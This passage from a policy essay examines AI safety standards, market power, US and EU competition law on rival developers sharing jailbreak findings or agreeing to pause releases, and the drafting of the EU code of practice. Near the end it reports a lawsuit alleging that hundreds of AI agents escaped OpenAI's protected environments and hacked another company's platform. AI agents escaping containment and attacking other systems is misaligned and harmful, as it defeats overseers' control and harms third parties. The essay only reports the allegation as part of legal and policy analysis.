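Better enforcement would not satisfy critics who worry about market power. If a few companies dominate an industry and also write its safety rules, they can shape the market even when everyone follows the rules honestly. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) warns that companies can use safety as a "moat", because a frightening risk makes it easier to justify measures that keep rivals out. The Trump administration, which rarely agrees with the Roosevelt Institute, voiced a similar suspicion about the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

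Hanley and Rao call that request a ruse, but they don't want the companies to stop talking about safety. They propose a structure for the talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their proposal treats permission to talk and immunity from the law as separate matters, though the companies tend to present them together.

Any such structure has to keep discussion of hazards apart from discussion of the market. One existing tool is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views conduct they are planning. ProMarket suggests using these letters to keep an AI security coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Two developers might tell the department that they want to meet monthly about jailbreaks, and list who will attend and what they will discuss. If they then discussed release dates, they would be going beyond what they had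 described.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest academic argument for treating AI as a monopoly problem. They find concentration at several layers of the industry and argue that an unregulated oligopoly, a market with few sellers, would harm national security and politics as well as the economy. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits afterwards. They also think important parts of AI are stable enough to regulate now, even though the technology is still developing.

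The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* disputes the premise. It describes a competitive market that new companies can enter, in which OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic seems to have an edge among businesses, both ahead of much older technology companies. Kahn's account of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that nearly matched the best American models in July 2026, also suggests that newcomers can still catch up.

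This is a good reply to the claim that a few giants have already won, but a weaker one to critics of the Standards Authority, because two of its three planners, OpenAI and Anthropic, are the successful newcomers. A restrictive standard would also put an open market at risk.

### How a safety standard can protect incumbents

A standard can favor large developers whatever its writers' motives. Suppose it requires a secure test laboratory, an outside auditor and staff to keep the records, which together cost every developer $20 million a year. That cost is roughly the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

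If a standard costs $20 million a year to meet, that is about 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $68 billion a year and 50% for one earning $40 million, a share 1,700 times as large. To recover the cost, the large company needs to raise its prices by about 0.03%. The small one would have to raise them by 50% without losing a customer, which it can't do while the large company sells something similar. A developer would need $1 billion in revenue for the cost to fall to 2%.

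The large company may even gain. Suppose ten of the smaller companies close, and a quarter of their combined $400 million in revenue moves to the large one. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $40 million, twice what the standard costs it. If it was already running the tests, the standard adds no cost. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A safety team could propose such a standard sincerely and still help its employer commercially.

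A standard's requirements can matter as much as the cost of meeting them. A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, fix a weakness and withdraw the model, but one that publishes an open-weight model can't reliably do any of this, because other people run their own copies. The White House Accord requires its signatories to monitor their models after release. If a standard required this of every developer, compliance would be routine for closed models and close to impossible for open ones. The rule may still be right if the model is dangerous, but a developer of closed models has little reason to look for an alternative that developers of open models could meet, such as stricter tests before publication.

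In September 2026, after Anthropic called for a slower pace and OpenAI for US-led technical standards, critics argued that both proposals were partly designed to entrench the leading companies, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). In the wider dispute over open-source AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been on opposite sides all year, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips to developers of open and closed models.

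### What a threshold or an exemption changes

Most models can't do the things that the most expensive tests are designed to detect. A capability threshold therefore applies the full standard only to models that score above a set level on a cheaper screening test, assumed here to cost $200,000. An exemption for small firms depends instead on the company's size, whatever its model can do. The table gives the yearly cost as a share of revenue for the same large and small companies.

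| Rule | Large company, dangerous model | Small company, harmless model | Small company, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone follows the full standard** | 0.03% | 50% | 50% |
| **Capability threshold** | 0.03% | 0.5% | 50% |
| **Exemption below $500 million in revenue** | 0.03% | 0% | 0%, and the model goes untested |

The threshold removes nearly all of the unfairness to the company with a harmless model. The exemption helps small firms more, but it also leaves out the dangerous model, which attackers can misuse whatever its developer earns. It also gives companies a reason to stay small, because one whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million becomes liable for $20 million, about 4% of its revenue.

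Even with a threshold, the small company with a dangerous model faces a bill it can't pay. Sharing the cost would help. If the large and small developers of dangerous models split their combined $40 million bill in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay about $24,000. Companies can pool the cost of laboratories and auditors, but not of the guards and secure computers that each needs on its own premises.

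Hassabis's plan would exempt models below its thresholds, so the critics' argument about cost applies to it less than they sometimes suggest. It still matters who sets the threshold, because incumbents could set it too low and bring harmless competitors under the full standard. Customers can also push exempt companies into the full standard by accident. A bank that buys only certified models would turn away a start-up whose model was exempt, unless the standards body also issued a certificate confirming that the model had scored below the threshold.

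### Statute, a public regulator and liability

Most critics of industry standards want Congress to act, but they disagree about which law it should pass. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency. They compare US technology policy to software that engineers have patched too often. In their view, each time the government stretches an old law to cover a new technology, the next problem becomes harder to fix, until the only choice is to rebuild. They want regulation to cover the markets around AI too, such as cloud computing, data and app stores, which a standard for testing models would not cover.

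*After the AI Crash* (2026) also proposes a new agency, utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. These measures would limit market power more than a safety standard would, but they would not establish how to test a model for biological risks. Wilkins wants workers and civil society to take part in the decisions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio takes a position closer to Hassabis's. According to Kahn, Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory, and independent audits of companies' compliance with the standard.

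Liability would instead make companies pay for harm after it happens. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the law to settle who is responsible before autonomous systems become entrenched. With clear liability, no committee has to write a technical standard, because each company can decide how to avoid being sued.

The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm in a year, and a victim who sues has a 50% chance of winning. A company rich enough to pay has an expected loss of $50 million, so it should be willing to spend $20 million on tests that remove the danger. A small company with $30 million in assets can lose at most that, so its expected loss is only $150,000, and it would do better to skip the tests. Liability therefore deters small companies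 least, and the fixed costs of testing are also hardest for them to bear. A compulsory test for dangerous models, with fees based on revenue, deals with both problems better than liability alone.

### The replies: slow laws, scarce staff and the need for something now

Supporters of industry standards answer that such a law may not arrive in time. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and by the end of the month the companies had signed the White House Accord. A law can also be delayed after it passes. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the toughest duties in their AI Act, some of them until 2028.

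The politics of federal legislation may be changing. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though they would still need the signature of a president who has opposed it. Private bodies can also be slow. The Frontier Model Forum took about a year to settle its information-sharing agreement.

A stronger reply is that public agencies are short of staff. *A FINRA for AI?* reports that the head of CAISI, the US safety institute, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. An agency that rejects people who have worked at the leading developers will struggle to find anyone who understands their models. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that industry funding would let a supervised body pay market wages,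 since government salary limits would not apply.

City Journal claims that nobody in government can work out the rules or should try to. CAISI's discovery of two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent is evidence against that. Congress could also raise salaries at a public agency and fund them with a levy on developers, so that the industry would pay without gaining control.

The last reply is that companies are releasing powerful models now, and testers need some standard to work with. Hanley and Rao accept a version of this by offering an interim structure. But the temporary arrangement could become permanent, because legislators feel less pressure to act once a standard exists. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses the industry of "fickle policy promises", pointing out that companies called themselves pro-regulation in 2023. An interim standard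 would be easier to trust if it had an expiry date and its sponsors had committed in writing to support a law to replace it.

### Which objections public oversight would answer

A public supervisor could address some of these complaints by demanding records, overruling a threshold that suited the incumbents, raising a fine that was too low, and hearing an appeal from a developer whose rivals had failed its model. Lawfare identifies the same gap in the Frontier Model Forum, which has no statutory basis, compulsory membership or government oversight.

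Fixed costs are a problem whoever writes the standards. A $20 million test takes half of a small company's revenue whether Congress, NIST or Google wrote it, and a statute is worse in one respect, because companies can't opt out of it. A public regulator without its own experts will also depend on the companies for information. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* notes that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and argues that a formal process would at least let outsiders take part. That is true of a supervised body with public hearings, but not of one that three companies set up among themselves.

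No domestic standard, public or private, reaches every dangerous model. Kahn points out that a foreign government could build one for its own military and never try to sell it in the United States. Oversight can also miss domestic systems. Better Markets complains that SR 26-2, the US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, leaves out generative AI and AI agents. Banks have some of the most experienced public supervisors in the country, but by this account they still write their own rules for the systems those supervisors understand least.

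## Whether competition law allows rivals to agree on safety

Rival developers have to talk to each other whether companies, governments or a standards body run the meetings, and agreements between rivals are closely scrutinized under US law. The law probably allows most of the safety work that developers now share, but probably doesn't allow them to agree among themselves to slow down, an idea that the heads of several AI companies publicly supported in September 2026.

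### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because its literal wording would cover almost any business contract. The plaintiff also has to prove an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model doesn't break section 1. Felstead notes that courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely because they watch each other and act alike.

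Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show how it helped competition, but they may still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have helped as much.

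Under US antitrust law, safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit that can justify an agreement between rivals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves because, they argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI developer would therefore struggle to defend a joint slowdown by arguing that competition is dangerous. It would have a better chance of defending shared tests by arguing that they improve the models or help customers tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

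The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made three months of service worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $3, so the total loss is $90 million and the award is $270 million. The subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies involved.

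### Protection for joint research and standards

The 1984 research act, as amended, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. It also limits damages for ventures that have notified the government, which would cut an award like the one above from $270 million to $90 million. The protected activities include "experimental production and testing of models". Congress was probably thinking of physical prototypes, but Felstead thinks the act would cover rivals who jointly design attacks on their AI models or agree on how to measure the models' robustness.

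The guarantee applies to companies "making or performing a contract", so it may not cover researchers who exchange results informally. The act also excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides a product, such as an agreement to delay a release.

Standards organisations have had similar protection since 2004, but only if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not qualify if the three companies wrote its standards in private. Even if it qualified, the limit on damages would protect the authority, not the companies taking part.

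Congress had good reason not to extend the limit to the participants. In 1980, US makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to attend a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The steel companies argued that burning plastic was a fire hazard. The association had fair rules, but the companies abused them. A plastic manufacturer sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

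### The legal risk of each kind of cooperation

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation between developers would survive a challenge. He doesn't grade the different kinds, but his analysis supports roughly this order:

| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint testing** | Low for released models | Access to an unreleased model reveals a rival's plans |
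| **Incident sharing** | Low | Reports include customers' data or launch dates |
| **Exchange of methods** | Low | Companies agree to use no other method |
| **Pooled computing** | Low to moderate | Companies agree to limit their computing outside the pool |
| **Standard-setting** | Moderate | Members write the standard to exclude a competitor |
| **Agreed pause** | High | The agreement restricts output by design |

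Joint testing is most useful before release, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. But a rival that tests an unreleased model learns what the developer will soon be selling, and may change its own prices or launch date in response. An outside tester could reduce this risk by telling the rival only about the flaws it found.

Felstead also warns that cooperation can gradually lead companies to divide the market. Two developers might save money by each specialising in testing for certain dangers. If one then sold only to businesses and the other only to consumers, with an understanding that each would stay out of the other's market, a court could condemn the arrangement *per se*.

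### Sharing a jailbreak

In the earlier example, company A finds a jailbreak that makes its model write working attack code, and warns company B. Both companies have signed a contract to share such findings, which counts as an agreement. But the contract doesn't set a price, divide customers or limit what either company sells, so a court would apply the rule of reason.

A plaintiff would have to show that the warning harmed competition. It might, for instance, have revealed that A was about to launch a new coding product and led B to hold back a price cut. If the warning contained only the wording of the attack and the models it worked on, the plaintiff would find it hard to show any harm. The benefit is easy to show, because B's customers get a safer product sooner and B still has every reason to compete with A. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on what members may share, and for what purpose,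 help A because they make it hard for the plaintiff to propose a less restrictive agreement.

A would very probably win, but its case could be weaker if A and B also agreed that neither would advertise its fix until both had one. That agreement would limit competition on safety, which customers may want.

An existing exemption may also cover the exchange. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, for cybersecurity purposes. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in applying the present wording to AI research but would prefer an express exemption. A's jailbreak fits the wording fairly well because it produces attack code, but a set of test questions about viruses doesn't. The act also has an expiry date, so companies that rely on it need Congress to keep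 renewing it.

### Agreeing to delay a release

Now suppose A and B agree that if either company's model can break into a well-defended network, neither will release a model of that strength for 90 days. The Supreme Court has treated agreements between rivals to limit output, like this one, as typical violations of the Sherman Act. A court could find it illegal without hearing any evidence about the risk of hacking.

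The companies' best precedent for a fuller hearing is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football broadcasts. The court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but the NCAA, the colleges' association, still lost. A and B could argue that courts have little experience with AI safety agreements, and that customers won't trust powerful models without common limits. The plaintiff would reply that developers already sell these models without agreeing to delay them.

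A and B would then face the same problem as the engineers. The benefit of the delay would come from suspending competition, and most of it would go to hospitals and other possible victims of an attack. The plaintiff could also suggest milder alternatives, such as letting each company delay its own model or asking Congress for a compulsory delay.

A pause can take other forms, and the form affects the risk. Felstead analyses four versions of a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a type of model when a test finds a dangerous ability:

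- **Each company decides for itself**, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- **The companies sign a contract to pause together.** The risk is considerable, as it is for A and B.
- **Each company signs a contract with the same auditor**, who tells all of them to pause when one company's model fails. One company's failed test still stops another company's work, but an independent auditor and an objective test would give them a better argument for the rule of reason.
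- **A law requires the pause.** Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The Seoul commitments are closest to the first version, because each company set its own thresholds and promised to hold back only its own models. That freedom weakens the commitments as a safety measure but also reduces the legal risk.

The Standards Authority, a private body with no federal supervisor, could come close to the third version if it told its members when to slow down. Demis Hassabis's original proposal would be easier to defend under antitrust law, depending on how much power Congress gave the federal overseer. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the fixed commissions charged by members of the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to supervise them.

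OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This promise could cause difficulty under competition law. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two would then have an agreement that removed a competitor from the market. The charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say how close it must be, so a lawsuit over the clause is unlikely until OpenAI acts on it.

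### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar ban, but EU law also has detailed exemptions that companies can apply to themselves. A 2023 regulation exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that joint research is "most likely to promote technical and economic progress" when the partners bring complementary skills. A group of leading AI developers could easily exceed the limit, and would then have to justify its agreement individually. With narrow exceptions, the exemption also excludes agreements that limit output or sales, so it wouldn't cover the delay agreed by A and B.

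The European Commission's guidelines of the same year are more lenient toward companies that agree on sustainability, for example by promising to stop using a polluting material. A sustainability standard is unlikely to cause concern if every competitor can help write it, no outsider has to follow it, members can do more than it requires, and it doesn't raise prices significantly. The Commission was thinking mainly of pollution and working conditions, but its definition of sustainability includes social goals, so an AI safety standard might qualify.

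The Commission can also count benefits to society if the product's customers are a substantial share of those who benefit. Developers could use this argument for a measure that protects the public from AI-assisted attacks, since so many of the people protected are their customers. The argument would be much harder to make in an American court after the engineers' case.

### The missing US guidance

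From 2000 to 2024, American companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published by the FTC and the Justice Department. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume that a joint project was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped the leading AI developers, but the guidelines at least explained how the agencies would analyse a project outside the zones.

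The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. Felstead argued in March 2026 that the commission might therefore be willing to write new guidelines. The agencies had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its survey of antitrust experts that November, the most common answer was still that guidance would help, which suggests the inquiry hadn't yet produced any.

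Those who ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from legal action if certain conditions are met, have different interests. Anthropic, which would take part in safety coordination, asked regulators in a 2024 submission to explain which kinds the law permits. Felstead, who works at the Center for Law & AI Risk, starts from the view that AI could cause a catastrophe. He wants new guidelines with an express safe harbour for safety research, or at least a promise to judge such research by the rule of reason. He also wants Congress to amend the 1984 act to allow pauses that are transparent, temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

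The Law Reform Institute's draft bill of May 2025 is narrower. It would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but nobody could claim damages for it. This compromise is sensible when one company warns another about a jailbreak. However, "assistance" is vague, and a company might try to stretch it to cover an agreed delay.

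Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a planned agreement. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that the third answer puts developers off, because they would have drawn attention to themselves and learned nothing. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, so the department could still sue later, and so could a subscriber.

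### The request for an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

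The Trump administration's first public response came three days after the essay. Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. He didn't name Anthropic, and he said that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy. His response doesn't contradict his earlier dissent, which was about guidelines explaining the law rather than an exemption from it.

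The companies' request seems to have grown, or at least officials and journalists came to understand it more broadly. Law360 later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed this request as "moat-digging". A waiver for conversations would only let engineers at A and B discuss whether a model was dangerous, while an exemption for a slowdown would also let the companies decide together what to do about it.

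Officials also have limited power to grant what Amodei asked for. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead mentions a law that might go further, section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence, and companies that carry them out may have a defence against antitrust claims. An agreement about models that can attack power grids might qualify, but the White House would have to sponsor it, and its officials had just accused the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

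### The suit against the four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They are asking for triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

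*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed "in public", and that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the supportive replies that day from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as the acceptance. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

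The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The statement helps their case because, if no company would slow down alone, a slowdown by all four would suggest an agreement. The same pressure is the usual justification for safety cooperation, so when companies explain publicly why they need to cooperate, plaintiffs may be able to use the explanation as evidence against them.

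The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs support any company that decides by itself to slow down, and don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also stresses that they don't oppose requests for regulation. Their decision not to challenge lobbying is sensible, because the courts generally protect it from antitrust claims, and it confines the case to what the companies agreed with each other.

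The plaintiffs' weakest point is whether there was an agreement. An agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down, but executives can all say that a slower pace would be good without committing their companies to anything. In the statements quoted in the press, nobody names a model they would delay or says for how long. OpenAI confirmed work on a standards body, which isn't a slowdown. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, for example by getting a better model later than they otherwise would have.

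The companies didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and the press had reported no ruling by early December 2026. A ruling may not settle whether a real agreement to slow down would be legal, because the judge could dismiss the case on the grounds that the statements don't amount to an agreement.

Companies can also be sued for being too careless. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other plaintiffs accuse the same four developers and Meta of breaking California law over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. They say hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform. Despite the law's name, this isn't an antitrust case. A company could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by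 making its own models safer without consulting its rivals, but it might then fall behind them.

### What each side would need to show

Most of the experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce think existing law can separate useful cooperation from collusion, although the Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name them or say how many there were. Proving this would take examples of valuable safety work done under the present rules. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models are good examples, but neither is known to have involved testing a rival's unreleased models. A favourable business review letter about testing unreleased models would be better evidence, especially if it came quickly. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

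The argument that legal uncertainty deters useful work is plausible. In the example with two developers, careful testing is the better choice when sharing adds more than 1 to a careful company's payoff. If sharing adds 1.2 but the legal risk subtracts 0.3, the net gain is only 0.9 and both companies go back to rushing. A fairly small legal risk can therefore change what the companies choose, even if they would eventually win in court.

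This side has no documented case of lawyers stopping a useful exchange. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models because they feared scrutiny, but the companies could equally have been protecting commercial secrets. The Forum and its members' lawyers and experts spent a year on their agreement, which is better evidence, though it shows delay rather than an abandoned project. The companies could strengthen this case by publishing a list of any exchanges their lawyers refused to approve.

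Opponents of an exemption fear that it would protect a cartel. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of companies setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel companies did. ProMarket warns that even a coalition formed to share security information and best practices could violate section 1. That may be true of a badly run coalition, but A's warning to B shows how companies can share information without much risk. To rule out a narrow exemption as well as a broad one, opponents would need to show that companies could abuse it even under tight conditions. Hanley and Rao try to avoid the problem by proposing structured talks that give companies no immunity.

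Companies could abuse an exemption for pauses. Suppose company A has the best model on the market, and company B is 30 days from releasing a better one. A reports that one of its experimental models has failed a hacking test, which triggers a 90-day pause for everyone. A keeps its lead for three extra months, and B can't easily tell whether the danger was real. The conditions Felstead suggests would help only if somebody other than the companies confirmed the danger before the pause began. A government agency could do this, but Congress could then give the agency the power to order the pause, and the companies would need no exemption to obey it.

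## Who is in the room, and how public needs are weighed against commercial ones

Cooperation can be lawful and benefit its participants while neglecting everyone else's needs. A forum's organisers mostly settle how much weight to give the public before it meets, and the forum seldom votes on the question. They settle it when they set the agenda and decide who has a seat or a vote, who pays, what stays confidential, what they will publish and who may object to a draft.

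Suppose a forum can afford three new shared tests, and five company members and five public members have equal votes on which to fund. If company staff draw up a shortlist of four, with three tests for weapons and one for hacking, the public members can only help decide which one to drop. They can't vote for a test for discrimination in hiring because it isn't on the list. The staff may have chosen in good faith, because weapons and hacking are the dangers they work on every day.

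Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-making process ends up serving the regulated industry at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts about how it might happen in US AI policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. They mentioned advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine. They worried that capture could lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasise some goals and neglect others. The channels they mentioned most often may not be the most effective.

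### How an agenda selects the harms

None of the Frontier Model Forum's four workstreams is about jobs, privacy or discrimination.

Some of this is reasonable. Rivals share an interest in stopping attacks that could work on all their models, whereas discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model. Employment law also already covers part of the discrimination problem.

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid shared standards on some risks. Customers buy AI models partly to do work that employees used to do, so a shared test of how many jobs a model could replace would measure one of its selling points. A shared privacy standard might restrict the data that companies train on. A company also has little to gain from a working group on whether people use its product too much. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that AI's addictiveness and its effects on human skills are overlooked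 risks, links current safety priorities to corporate-led initiatives and technical research.

A narrow agenda does little harm while everyone treats it as narrow. It matters more once a regulator or a large customer adopts the forum's work as the definition of safety, because there is then no test for the harms the forum never studied.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, came from a much larger and more public process and lists more harms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that companies must always assess and gives examples to help them decide which others to examine.

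| Harm | Frontier Model Forum | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons and hacking** | Workstreams | Always assessed |
| **Loss of human control** | A category for information sharing | Always assessed |
| **Manipulation of large groups** | No workstream | Always assessed |
| **Discrimination and privacy** | No workstream | Examples to consider |
| **Jobs** | No workstream | Not named, though "economic security" is an example to consider |

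The public process added manipulation to the compulsory list, but it still put weapons and hacking ahead of the harms that trade unions and civil rights groups usually raise.

### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code describes one way to meet them. Lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the act late and left the provisions on it vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), so the code's drafters had a lot to decide.

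The European Commission's AI Office began the process of drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants. It appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups and write the text. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts released a draft in each round, which participants discussed in working groups and could comment on in writing within two weeks. The experts also held separate workshops with the companies that build the models before writing the next draft. They released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

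Independent chairs drafted the code, unlike the Forum's reports, which the companies write themselves. But the companies got more of the chairs' attention. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that US companies made up nearly half of those invited to separate company workshops. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups and small businesses, could not attend. In the working groups, their representatives could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, from which the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Sources also told the investigators that participants never received minutes of the company workshops, despite a promise to distribute them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

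Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Both complaints can be accurate. If each kind of meeting lasted two hours, 30 companies would have had four minutes each, and 350 organisations about 20 seconds each.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the company workshops. A better defence, also in that description, is that the companies are the code's "main addressees" and will have to carry it out. The AI Act also gives them the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one, so lawmakers had chosen unequal access before the AI Office arranged any meetings.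 Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the process could be seen as a compromise, because the act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

Private access near the end of drafting is harder to defend, because other participants can hardly object to wording they have not seen. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year.

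The Commission also hired three consultancies to help run the process. One, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. Another was the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose paying members include the largest technology companies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory was among the groups behind a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising is the more sensitive task because a summary can leave out an argument.

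### What changed between the drafts

The second draft, in December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most advanced models would have to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this assessment to become optional, in confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft made it optional, so a company would have to examine the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

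The copyright rules also became weaker. The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets companies got from others, while the third called only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

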